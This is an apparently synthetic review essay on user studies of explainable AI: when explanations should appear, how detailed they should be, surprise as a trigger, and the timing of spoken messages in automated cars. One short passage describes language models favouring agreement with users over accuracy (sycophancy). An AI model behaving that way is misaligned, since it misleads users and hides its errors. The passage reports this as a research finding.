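# When and How Users Want AI Systems to Explain Themselves: Timing, Detail, Control and Feedback

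## What an explanation is, and how studies test what users want

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them. An explanation is information that a system gives about why or how it produced an output or took an action. For example, a bank's software may give the reason for a loan refusal, a car may display why it is braking, and a medical program may list the symptoms behind a diagnosis. People differ in whether they want such information, when they want it and how much of it they will read. Their preferences also often differ from what helps them understand a system or make good decisions, so researchers have to study the two separately.

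*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of an explanation and merges them into one: a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a thing, in a given context and for a given goal. "Someone" stands for a group, since the owner of a smart coffee machine and the worker who repairs it need to know different things about it. A stricter version also requires the information to be provably correct and the gain in understanding to be measurable. That is a sensible target for engineers, but it suits experimenters badly. They often want to test whether explanations confuse people, which the broader definition leaves open, while under the stricter one a confusing explanation would not count as an explanation.

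### One loan refusal, five explanations

Suppose a bank's model scores every loan application. The average score is 62, and the bank approves any application that scores at least 60. One applicant scores 48, so the bank refuses the loan. It could explain the refusal in any of the following ways.

| Form | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| One-line reason | We refused the loan because your existing debts are too high for your income. |
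| Short feature attribution | Two things counted most against you: debt payments at 45% of income (−12 points) and two late payments in the past year (−7). |
| Full list of features | Average score 62. Debt payments at 45% of income −12; two late payments −7; eight months in current job −3; loan of €12,000 −1; monthly income of €2,400 +2; oldest account nine years old +3; savings of €6,000 +4. Your score: 48. |
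| Rule | We refuse nearly all applications in which debt payments exceed 40% of income and the applicant has paid late in the past year. |
| Counterfactual | If your debt payments had taken 30% of your income instead of 45%, we would have approved the loan. |

All five explanations can be true of the same decision. A feature attribution lists the inputs that mattered and how much each counted. The short version leaves out the fact that savings counted in the applicant's favour. The full list includes it but gives the reader five more items to read. The rule also applies to other applicants, so a reader could use it to guess what would happen to a friend's application. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. It gives the applicant something to act on but doesn't mention the late payments.

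Explanations can also take other forms, such as examples of similar past cases, or a confidence score that shows how certain the system is but not why. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) also separates local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which cover how the system works in general. Four of the bank's messages are local, while the rule is closer to global.

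Complexity means how much an explanation contains and how hard it is to take in. Counting items captures only part of this. The rule is much shorter than the full list, but the reader has to hold two conditions in mind and notice that both must apply. Experimenters have varied the number of factors, of conditions and of steps, and a result about one may not hold for the others. Complexity is also different from completeness. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) drew four needs from 58 studies of end users: completeness, format, accuracy and up-to-date information. A more complete explanation is usually more complex, so meeting the need for completeness can make an explanation harder to take in.

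### When an explanation appears, and who asks for it

Leue and colleagues define explanation timing by comparing the time of the explanation, tE, with the time of the event it explains, tX. The explanation comes before the event if tE < tX, during it if tE = tX, and after it if tE > tX. The bank could describe its scoring before anyone applies, show which records it is checking while the software runs, or send its reasons with the refusal.

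The definition works only if the event is specified. When an AI system advises a loan officer, the system's recommendation is one event and the officer's decision is another. A reason printed under the recommendation comes after the recommendation but before the decision, so two studies could label the same display differently, one as "after" and the other as "before".

Explanations also differ in whether they appear automatically or only when the user asks (on demand). Leue and colleagues describe a traffic management system that does both. It sends a passenger in an autonomous vehicle an unrequested message that roadworks make another route faster. An ambulance driver approaching a junction he cannot see clearly asks the system how to get through. Many designs mix the two, and Haque and colleagues found that users received a basic explanation automatically and could request more.

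User control means that the user can choose whether, when, in what form and in how much detail an explanation appears. On-demand explanation is one form of it. A "Why?" button lets the user choose whether to see an explanation and, to some extent, when. A setting that switches between the bank's short attribution and its full list lets the user choose the amount of detail. Evidence from a study that people like one of these controls does not show that they want the other.

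These design questions go back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University built one of them, MYCIN, to advise doctors on infectious diseases, and *The Structure of the MYCIN System* lists an explanation program as one of its three main parts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, reproduces a session in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays its current goal (finding the category of the organism), the laboratory facts it already has, and the rule that needs the missing answer. A second WHY moves one level up, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW shows where a fact came from, which in one case was the doctor's own answer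 to question 11. Doctors got these explanations on demand during the consultation and set the depth by repeating the command or stopping. A separate component answered broader questions during or after the session. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) argued that such a program must also tailor its explanations to its users' needs and characteristics.

### Feedback

"Feedback" has several meanings in this literature. Suppose the loan officer works through 20 applications with AI advice. The officer might receive feedback on their own results, such as a message that they judged 14 of the applications correctly, or feedback on the AI, such as a message that its last recommendation was wrong. The officer can also give the system feedback by marking an explanation as too long or correcting an income figure.

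Performance feedback is information about how well users, or users and the AI together, are doing. It is reinforcing when it confirms and strengthens correct use. The officer cannot tell from a score of 14 out of 20 alone whether the six mistakes came from following bad advice or from rejecting good advice. The officer also needs to know when the AI was right. The AI may also give the feedback, as in the learning study *Tell me more, tell me more* (Förster, Broder and colleagues, 2025).

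### What the studies measure

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed measuring six things: the quality of the explanation, users' satisfaction with it, their understanding of the system, the curiosity that leads them to seek explanations, whether their trust and reliance are appropriate, and how well the person and the system perform together. Most experiments measure a few of these. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, still describes evaluation in the field as rather technical and not focused enough on what users need.

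Several common measures rely on what participants report. Researchers ask them which version they like or would choose (stated preference) and have them rate their satisfaction and trust. Participants usually rate workload, the mental effort of using the system, as well, although some researchers track eye movements or test memory instead.

Other measures compare participants' answers with a correct answer. To test understanding, an experimenter can show participants a new loan application and ask what the model would do with it. Decision accuracy is the share of decisions the user gets right. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) adds that a fair comparison of AI systems with and without explanations must also check each system's own ability, because the one that explains itself may be weaker.

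Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A study that measures only how often users accept the AI's advice can make a harmful explanation look successful. For example, suppose an officer makes 100 approve-or-refuse decisions with an AI that is right 80 times. Without explanations, the officer follows 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, accepting 80 recommendations and deciding 84 cases correctly (72 by following the AI and 12 by overriding it). With persuasive explanations, the officer follows 76 of the correct recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises to 92, but correct decisions fall to 80.

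Mueller and colleagues argue that a good explanation should produce both justified trust and justified mistrust, so that people know which tasks to hand over to the system. Higher trust is therefore not a good result in itself. They warn that extra explanatory material can make a system seem more trustworthy without improving people's understanding of it. They connect this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex things.

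The same caution applies to users' reports of their own understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. It also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that neither subjective ratings nor tests of users' mental models reliably predict how well a person and an AI will perform as a team. Even real understanding may not be enough for good team performance. Someone can know how the loan model weighs debt and still miss the case in which it has the wrong income figure. Shymanski et al. focus on satisfaction and comprehension because team performance was not a goal of the explanations they studied. That seems right, because the measure should depend on what the explanation is for.

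### Comparing versions, and the size of a difference

In a within-subject design, every participant uses every version of the explanation, while in a between-subject design each uses only one and researchers compare the groups. The within-subject design suits questions about preference, since people can hardly choose between versions they have not seen. It also compares each person's ratings with their own, so a tendency to give high ratings distorts the results less. But earlier versions affect how participants respond to later ones, because participants get tired or carry over what they have learned. Varying the order only partly solves this, so separate groups are often safer for tests of learning.

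Within-subject studies often report a paired effect size called dz. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula:

dz = mean of the differences ÷ standard deviation of the differences

Suppose five people rate a short and a long explanation from 1 to 7. They give the short one 6, 5, 4, 6 and 5, and the long one 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4, in the same order. The differences are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives a dz of about 1.4. In another group of five, the differences are 3, 1, −1, 1 and 1. The mean is still 1, but one person prefers the long version and the standard deviation is 1.41, twice as large. The dz is therefore only about 0.7, because this group's preferences are less consistent, though equally strong on average.

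*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* treats dz as a signal-to-noise ratio for a sample. It does not tend to grow as more people take part, unlike the t-statistic that researchers use to test for significance, which equals dz times the square root of the number of pairs. A common convention treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but Lakens calls these values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature.

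Comparing effect sizes across study designs is risky. Lakens takes two sets of scores with means of 7.7 and 8.7 and computes partial eta squared, which expresses an effect as a share of variation. The result is 0.26 if the scores come from different people and 0.71 if they come from the same people, although the means differ by one point in both cases. A large dz for satisfaction is also evidence only about satisfaction, not about other outcomes.

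### The present literature

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review in the journal *Information Systems Frontiers*, covers 107 experimental papers. Reinhard and colleagues searched 20 leading journals and conference series in May 2025, kept 74 of the 853 papers they found, and added 33 by following citations. According to the tally in the appendix, 51 papers measured trust and 35 measured task performance, but only 19 measured users' understanding of the AI, sometimes by self-report alone, and 7 measured whether users caught its errors. Explanations of why a system reached an output appear in 74 of the 107 papers, and counterfactuals in 14. Most experiments ran online, and many used mock-ups instead of a working AI. Results on task performance conflict, and a meta-analysis by Haag (2026) found that, on average, explanations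 improve it little beyond AI advice alone. The tally has no column for when explanations appear or who triggers them, and Reinhard and colleagues list on-demand explanations from generative AI, AI agents and long-term effects among the subjects that still need research. Their search covered only information systems and human–computer interaction, so it could easily have missed work in transport or medical journals.

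## Whether people want an explanation: a survey, a dating site and a diagnosis system

In *XAIR*, Xu, Todi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 506 people about whether they want explanations from AI. The survey was part of a Meta project on augmented reality, in which glasses or a headset add computer images to what the wearer sees. The researchers wanted guidelines for when such glasses should explain their suggestions. Timing matters more on glasses than on a laptop because glasses can display text at any moment, even while the wearer is driving.

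Respondents saw pictures and descriptions of five scenes from an ordinary weekday. The glasses recommended music while the user brushed their teeth, a podcast for the drive to work, music for a workout, a recipe at dinner time and an extra spice for the dish. For each scene, respondents said whether they would want an explanation (yes, no or neutral). Those who said yes then chose how often they would want it: always or frequently; depending on the context; or rarely or never. They also chose between short and detailed explanations and between reading and hearing them. At the end, everyone picked the kinds of explanation they would find useful.

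Most respondents (89.7%) wanted explanations, but only 13.8% wanted them all the time, while 63.4% wanted them only when the need arose. Most people apparently want explanations to be available but not always shown. If all three percentages are shares of the full sample, about one respondent in eight said they wanted explanations but also said they would rarely or never want one.

No kind of explanation appealed to a majority of respondents. They most often picked information about the data a system uses and the outputs it can produce (41.5%), followed by how the system works in general (37.1%), why it did or didn't produce a result (31.6%) and how certain it is (30.6%). Xu and colleagues still advise designers to show the "why" first, based on expert workshops and earlier research. Nearly half of respondents (48.3%) thought detailed explanations would be useful. Respondents tended to prefer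 audio for scenes with a lot to look at, such as driving.

The researchers also interviewed 20 of the respondents for an hour each. The interviewees said they needed explanations mainly when an output was new to them or looked odd. The researchers also found two reasons for not wanting explanations. People who knew little about AI didn't realise what explanations could be used for, while some who worked on AI felt they already knew the algorithms well enough. About 10% of the AI workers in the survey declined explanations, but that is only around four of 42 people.

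Xu and colleagues derived a rule from these results and the workshops. The glasses should always have an explanation ready but should normally wait for the user to ask. They should explain automatically only if the user has time and attention to spare and at least one other condition is met: the output surprises or confuses the user, it is unfamiliar, or the model is uncertain. For example, a reminder to take an umbrella on a sunny morning should come with the afternoon's forecast. A car that speaks only about important events follows a similar idea. However, some participants in *Less or More* (2025), a study of very small devices, liked having explanations always on view.

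### What a "yes" in a survey is worth

*Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) describes a "why-not mentality" in which people asked whether they would want a particular explanation tend to say yes because they see no downside. Open questions avoid this but have a hypothetical bias of their own, since people must work out which explanations they might have wanted. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) tried to reduce the problem by asking people about needs that had come up when they actually used a program.

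Both objections apply to the augmented-reality survey. Respondents didn't have to read an explanation while brushing their teeth or following a recipe. The five scenes also showed ordinary recommendations with nothing obviously wrong in them, so the evidence about odd outputs comes mostly from the 20 interviews. The 89.7% suggests that few people object to explanations, but it is a weaker guide to how many would open one.

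Counting how often people open explanations can instead understate their interest. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), nine users of a program that gave hints on a problem never opened the optional explanation of those hints. Four saw no need for it and two wanted to concentrate on the problem, but the other three hadn't noticed the button, which a usage log wouldn't show.

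### Five Top Picks, or two, or ten

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by creating a surprise and measuring how people react. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations*, did this with an invented dating site, smartmatch.com. The 227 participants were US residents who described themselves as single. They answered typical dating-site questions about their interests and the traits they found desirable in others. They then read that the site normally generated five "Top Picks" for each user.

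Some participants got the promised five, with a message confirming this was normal. Others got two or ten, with a message saying the number was unusual. The researchers crossed these three outcomes with three levels of transparency: a detailed explanation of the matching algorithm, a concise one, or none. That made nine groups of about 25 people each. Participants then rated their trust in the system and how well they thought they understood it.

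Penn State's *To explain or not*, a university article about the experiment, describes the results a little differently from the paper's own abstract:

| Top Picks shown | What helped trust, according to Sun and colleagues | What helped trust, according to Penn State |
|---|---|---|
| Five, as promised | A concise explanation worked better than a detailed one | Participants trusted the system without an explanation |
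| Ten | A detailed explanation | A simple explanation |
| Two | A detailed explanation | A detailed explanation |

In both accounts, people who got too few picks needed a detailed explanation. The accounts differ on people who got ten, and the abstract deserves more weight because it is the researchers' own summary of their data. But each group had about 25 people, so a difference between "simple" and "detailed" could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

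Sun had expected people who got ten picks to accept the good news without question, and was surprised that they were curious about the reason. Sun suggests that someone who gets two or ten picks may suspect they have done something wrong or that something is wrong with them. If so, they may want the explanation partly to learn about themselves. Participants could request more information, but Penn State doesn't report how many requests followed each outcome, so the experiment provides better evidence about trust than about whether people want an explanation.

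Earlier experiments also found that explanations protect trust after a disappointment. *How Much Information* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied people whose peers had graded their work. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless an explanation made the algorithm more transparent. But too much information eroded their trust again. In *What Are You Hiding*, a program predicted from a person's writing whether their emotions were positive or negative. Transparency limited the loss of trust when the prediction clashed with what the user expected.

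The three experiments had different results when the system did what people expected. On the dating site, a concise explanation worked best. Transparency made no difference to people who got the grade they expected, but transparency made the emotion program seem less accurate to users whose expectations the program had met.

In all three cases, "helped" means that people thought better of the system. On the dating site, the number of picks depended on the experimental group, not on how good the matches were. Participants could not check whether the algorithm deserved their trust.

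### A diagnosis that changes

Surprises can also build up over time, for example when a treatment stops working. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) had 80 students at Michigan Technological University play patients with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated AI system called MediBot. It diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the symptoms, and recommended a diet. The patient felt better at first and then worse. After several weeks without a recovery, MediBot ordered tests and changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease. The six simulated weeks took about 20 minutes, with crosswords between them.

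One group received no explanations. Another began with a tutorial on how MediBot works, including a warning that it starts with the most likely disease and can therefore be wrong in a particular case. Every week, a third group saw a chart of each disease's probability and a written reason for MediBot's decision. After each week, participants rated six things from 1 to 21, including their satisfaction, their trust and how accurate MediBot seemed.

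The weekly explanations had their largest effect around the change of diagnosis, when they typically prevented a significant fall in the ratings. This dependence on timing was statistically significant for every rating except trust. The tutorial did little to soften the fall, even though it had described this situation. At the end, however, both groups that had received explanations agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.63 points for the tutorial group and 0.73 for the weekly explanation group.

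In a second experiment, Alam and Mueller tested different forms of explanation on 113 other students. This time MediBot first suspected giardia, an infection, then irritable bowel syndrome, and finally coeliac disease. Participants received no explanation, a written reason, a written reason with charts, or a written reason with examples of past patients. The groups barely differed in weeks 1 and 2 and did not differ in weeks 5 and 6. In weeks 3 and 4, while the patient remained ill and the diagnosis was in doubt, the groups given charts or examples were more satisfied than the others and thought MediBot was more accurate. On most measures, a written reason alone was no better than no explanation.

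Alam and Mueller conclude that explanations help most when the AI is making errors. More precisely, the explanations helped when the patient could see that something was wrong. In the study with 80 students, MediBot's diagnosis was wrong from the first week, but participants had no reason to doubt it until the symptoms returned.

It is also unclear whether higher satisfaction was good for the patient. Alam and Mueller value it because real patients might abandon the system at this point, seek a second opinion or stop following its advice. But the patient in the story had coeliac disease, and a dissatisfied patient who saw another doctor in week 3 might have sooner had the test that would have corrected the diagnosis. Alam and Mueller could reply that MediBot made the best diagnosis from the information it had, so its error doesn't prove that the system is bad. That is a reason to keep using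 MediBot in general, but a patient who is still ill has good reason to question this diagnosis.

### Does surprise create the demand?

Researchers often explain results like these by saying that people ask for explanations because something surprised them. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that non-experts generally trust household robots and similar products, so when they ask for an explanation, it is probably because the system did something they didn't expect.

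In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested whether surprise at a robot's actions is linked to wanting an explanation. They asked 33 students, researchers and teaching staff to imagine a robot helping in a kitchen. In one example from the paper, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it first goes to open the dishwasher because it can't do that with its hands full. For each scene, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

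Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The odds are the share of people who want an explanation divided by the share who don't. If the researchers entered the surprise ratings into their statistical model unchanged, the model predicts that about 42% of people would want an explanation even with no surprise at all, rising to 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at a rating of 3.

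The 120 answers came from only 33 people, so the interval is probably too narrow. Participants also reported their surprise and their wish for an explanation at the same time, and someone who finds robots puzzling may score high on both. Every scene contained an action the researchers considered unexpected, so the study has no routine behaviour for comparison.

Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, made that comparison. They described an automated text classifier, a program that sorts writing into categories, and varied whether its output matched what people would expect. When it did, most participants wanted no explanation. Most of the others wanted a factual one that named the features of the text behind the result.

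Unexpected outputs changed the kind of explanation people wanted. Suppose the program files a friendly thank-you letter under "complaints". A factual explanation would point to the words "broken" and "refund" in the letter. A mechanistic explanation would describe how the program works inside, for instance that it weighs individual words and ignores their order. Participants who answered in their own words leaned towards mechanistic explanations, while those who chose from a list agreed less with one another. The leaning makes sense, because a strange result may make someone doubt the whole program and want to know more than which words led to it. But the preference was slight and depended on how the researchers asked, so it is a weak basis for a design rule.

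Surprise is a good sign that someone will want an explanation, but people also want explanations for other reasons, so a lack of surprise is a much weaker sign that they won't. In *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024), participants thought explanations of search results would be especially valuable when they were looking for a product to use or a place to visit, and considered them clutter when the search had a single, clear answer. What they stood to lose from a bad result mattered, even if nothing about it was strange. Novelty can also make people want an explanation without surprising them. A listener with no expectations about a song they have never heard may still wonder why the glasses chose it. *Finding Uncommon Ground* cites earlier research in which users wanted explanations to feel more confident in their own decisions.

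### Errors that do not surprise the user

A user who asks for explanations only when something looks odd will miss the errors that look normal. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Twelve of the wrong ones look odd, and so do ten of the correct ones. The user opens 22 explanations and may catch up to 12 errors, but misses the other eight.

One possible remedy is to show explanations automatically, so that the explanation itself surprises the user. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 people who judged six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV, saw an algorithm's suitability score and gave their own rating from 0 to 100. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

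Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the score. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards too, so that a careful reader could catch the error. In one chart, an applicant's final grade and English greatly lowered the score, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

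People noticed many of the errors without help. They rated inaccurate scores as more unexpected than accurate ones (3.4 against 2.7 on a five-point scale). Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points when it was wrong and 15 when it was right. In the researchers' analysis, surprise accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust, but for less than half of its effect on how far people's ratings were from the algorithm's. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people also stayed close to whatever number they had seen. The finding about surprise needs some caution because participants reported their surprise and trust together, and the researchers made surprise central to their analysis only after registering their original plan.

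The charts did not make the inaccurate scores any more surprising. Participants who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better, but they stayed closer to its inaccurate scores than participants without charts did, even though the charts contained information that could have exposed the errors. For accurate scores, the charts made almost no difference.

This makes it less clear that explanations succeeded on the dating site and in the diagnosis studies, where they kept people's opinion of a system high after it had disappointed them. Hunsicker and colleagues could compare people's decisions with correct ones, and they found that a similar reassurance did harm. They tested only one kind of chart and one large error that always ran in the same direction, so it's uncertain how large the problem is elsewhere. The experiment also measured surprise and trust, not requests for explanations,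 so it can't show whether the participants who missed an error would have asked for one.

Systems that try to detect when a user needs an explanation can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues designed a program in which a robot keeps a list of the actions a user expects after each of its own actions. The robot explains its next action only if that action is not on the list, and then adds it. This saves the user from repeated explanations, but it only detects unexpected actions. After opening the dishwasher, the robot might load a wooden chopping board that the hot water will ruin, and it would say nothing because people expect it to load the dishwasher next.

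*Identifying Explanation Needs* proposes watching for signs that a user needs an explanation, such as facial expressions or moving back and forth between screens. These signs depend on the user being confused, so a user who is confidently wrong may show none of them. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for checking whether algorithms are fair, some participants hurried through the tutorial and skipped the details. Several of them were overconfident and had not understood the tool. How often people clicked or hovered over explanations was unrelated to their understanding, partly because both curious and confused people did it.

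Users can also miss a model's errors when it agrees with them. Language models tend to prioritize agreeing with the user over being accurate, which is called sycophancy. A study by Sun and the computer scientist Tina Wang, described in the University of Florida's *Yuan Sun co-authors articles on AI sycophancy* (2026), found that sycophancy can affect users' trust. A wrong answer that repeats what users already believe is unlikely to surprise them, so they have little reason to ask how the model reached it.

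The model's own uncertainty is the one trigger for an explanation in the augmented-reality guidelines that doesn't depend on the user's expectations. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the glasses turn on do-not-disturb mode because they estimate an 80% chance that the wearer is working, and they explain this in case the wearer isn't. Such an explanation can expose an error before anyone suspects it, provided that the model is less confident when it is wrong. Warnings about confident errors have to come from elsewhere, such as a second source of data or a person who judges the case before seeing the AI's answer.

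## When an automated car should speak: before, after, later or not at all

An automated car has only a few seconds to explain a lane change before making it, whereas a search result can be explained whenever the user has time. The passenger may also be busy with a message or a film. Several driving experiments have therefore varied when the car speaks, and a recent one also tested whether some of the car's messages should come later or not at all.

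The results depend partly on what the person in the car has to do. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 2, a person supervises the car, and at Level 3, they must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car handles the whole trip within the conditions it is built for, and the people inside are passengers. An explanation can help a driver act, but a Level 4 passenger can do little in response, so it mainly affects how they feel.

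### Seven seconds before, or one second after

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people with an average age of 27 in a driving simulator, a real Nissan surrounded by projected roads. The car drove itself at Level 4, and participants could not take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes. Three times in each drive, the car did something unexpected but reasonable, such as pulling over for a police car or choosing another route. The drives differed in when the car explained this:

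| Drive | When the car spoke | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Never | None |
| Before | 7 seconds before it acted | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| After | Within 1 second after it acted | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Permission | Before it acted, with a request for approval 7 seconds later | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

In the permission drive, participants answered aloud and could stop the action by saying "no". After each drive, they rated their trust, anxiety and mental workload. They also rated how well eight adjectives, such as "intelligent" and "reliable", described the car, and these ratings gave a preference score. At the end, they ranked the four drives by trust.

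Participants rated their trust significantly higher when the car explained itself before acting than in any of the other three drives. They also preferred this car to the one that gave no explanation and the one that asked permission. Du and colleagues conclude that people also preferred explanations before the action to explanations after it, but they don't report a preference comparison between those two. The evidence for explaining before rather than after acting therefore comes mainly from the trust ratings.

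When the researchers averaged the "before" and "after" drives, neither trust nor preference differed significantly from the drive without explanations. Explanations helped in one of the two averaged drives but not in the other, so this result shows only that adding an explanation does not guarantee a benefit.

Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the drives, but both were low, so there was little room for explanations to reduce them. Average anxiety was 2.6 on a seven-point scale, and average workload was 3.5 out of 20. Participants knew they were in a laboratory, and the researchers had told them that the car could handle every situation as well as an average human driver. People on a real motorway might be more anxious, and explanations might then do more to calm them.

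Trust ratings were lower in the permission drive than in the "before" drive, although Du and colleagues had expected the right to refuse an action to raise trust. Participants also judged the car that asked permission to be less intelligent, perhaps because they thought it couldn't decide for itself. But when they ranked the drives, the permission drive did about as well as the "before" drive and better than the other two. The questionnaire asked about qualities such as competence and predictability, while the ranking let people use their own idea of trust. Someone can feel safer with a car that asks first and still think it less capable. The permission drive gave people control over the car's actions, which is different from control over its explanations.

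Some of the difference in trust could also come from what happened on the road. All four drives contained the same three types of event (other drivers, police vehicles and changes of route), but the events themselves differed. Only the "after" drive had a truck that stopped abruptly, and only the permission drive had unclear lane markings.

### Why earlier results seemed to conflict

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether explanations in cars help. Du and colleagues compare four of them, all with lower levels of automation than their own experiment.

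Koo and colleagues (2015) studied a car that braked for an obstacle without the driver's input. Before braking, it told the driver what it was doing ("the car is braking"), why ("obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers felt best about the car when they heard only the reason. They drove most safely when they heard both messages, but this also produced the highest workload. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove least safely. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reports that these drivers tried to take back control without understanding why the car had braked.

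In another experiment, Koo and colleagues (2016) found that spoken alerts before the car acted made drivers less anxious and more alert, and gave them a greater sense of control. Forster and colleagues (2017) found that people trusted a car more, and thought it easier to use, when a voice announced what the car was about to do. Körber and colleagues (2018) tested a car that asked the driver to take over and explained why only afterwards. These explanations did not significantly increase trust, but drivers felt they understood the system and the reasons for its requests better.

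Du and colleagues attribute the conflict to timing, because the explanations that raised trust or preference came before the car acted and the one that did not came after. Their own experiment, which compared the two timings directly, supports this. An earlier study by Haspiel and colleagues (2018) also favoured explanations before the action, but it shares several researchers with theirs, so its support is not fully independent.

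Besides timing, the experiments differed in who acted. Körber's drivers had just had to take the wheel, while the drivers in the other experiments heard about something the car was going to do itself. The "how" message in Koo's 2015 experiment left out the reason for the car's action, and it led to worse driving even though it came before the action.

Late explanations may also have a benefit that trust ratings don't measure. Körber's drivers reported better understanding, which could help them the next time the car hands over control. Du and colleagues did not test what their participants understood, so their results do not show whether people learned as much from hearing the reason a second after the action as from hearing it seven seconds before.

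### A car that chooses its moments

Three messages in seven minutes are easy to tolerate, but a car that announced every pedestrian, slowdown and roadworks sign on a trip across a city would soon become tiresome. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested whether the car should speak more selectively.

The study's 41 participants were aged 19 to 30, and most had never been in an automated car. They wore a virtual reality headset and sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car, with their real hands and phone visible in part of the view. At different times, they watched the road, did a counting task on the phone, which paused for advertisements, or watched a video with no planned breaks. The researchers scripted one important and one less important event for each activity.

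Under one policy, the car played a recorded message as soon as each event began. Under the other, selective policy, it played the message immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all.

 

For events where the car spoke under both policies, it played the same recording. Each participant experienced all six events under both policies and rated each one from 1 to 7. Each pair in the table gives the rating when the car always spoke at once, then the rating under the selective policy.

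| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (important) | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone (less important) | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle (important) | Counting task | At once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
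| Later arrival time (less important) | Counting task | After 20 seconds | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point (important) | Watching a video | After 20 seconds | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown (less important) | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Across the six events, the selective policy lowered the average rating for interruption from 3.71 to 2.14, a large effect (dz = −1.07). It raised appropriateness from 4.50 to 5.09, a smaller effect (dz = 0.38). Trust was nearly the same under both policies (4.95 and 4.96), but usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71.

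The loss of usefulness came almost entirely from the three events on which the car stayed silent. Their average usefulness fell from 4.04 to 2.45, while that of the two delayed messages barely changed (4.54 and 4.50). Delay works for information that stays true and relevant, so it would not work for a warning about a sudden stop. But a passenger who learns 20 seconds late that the trip will take longer can still message whoever is waiting, and a blocked drop-off point is still blocked.

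Some of these results were almost inevitable, because a message the car never gives can hardly interrupt anyone or be very useful. The appropriateness ratings are more informative, since participants could reasonably have favoured either policy. The selective policy was rated significantly more appropriate for the two events with delayed messages and for the mild slowdown. Staying silent about the pedestrian or the work zone did not significantly improve its ratings.

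Delaying messages may have helped because it avoided interrupting people mid-task. Hamid and colleagues cite work in which people interrupted mid-task took longer, made more mistakes and felt more annoyed than people interrupted at a task boundary, where one piece of work ends and another begins. The delayed message about the arrival time came at such a boundary, during a break in the counting task. But the message about the drop-off point came during the video, which had no planned breaks, and its ratings improved by about as much, so boundaries can't explain the whole benefit. The events also differed in importance, and the researchers did not measure how quickly people returned to their task or how much of the message they remembered.

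Both policies gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same time, which makes that event a useful check. Participants still found the message slightly more interrupting under the selective policy, perhaps because a voice stands out more in a quiet car. The difference was 0.56 points, compared with reductions of about 1.5 to 2.3 points for the other events, so it does not undermine the main result.

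### Silence and the passenger's doubts

The researchers had the car stay silent about the pedestrian because a passenger watching the road could see the pedestrian and feel the car slow down. Some participants agreed that a spoken message would add nothing. Others wanted the message, including one who said that hearing about an event "confirms that the car noticed the event too".
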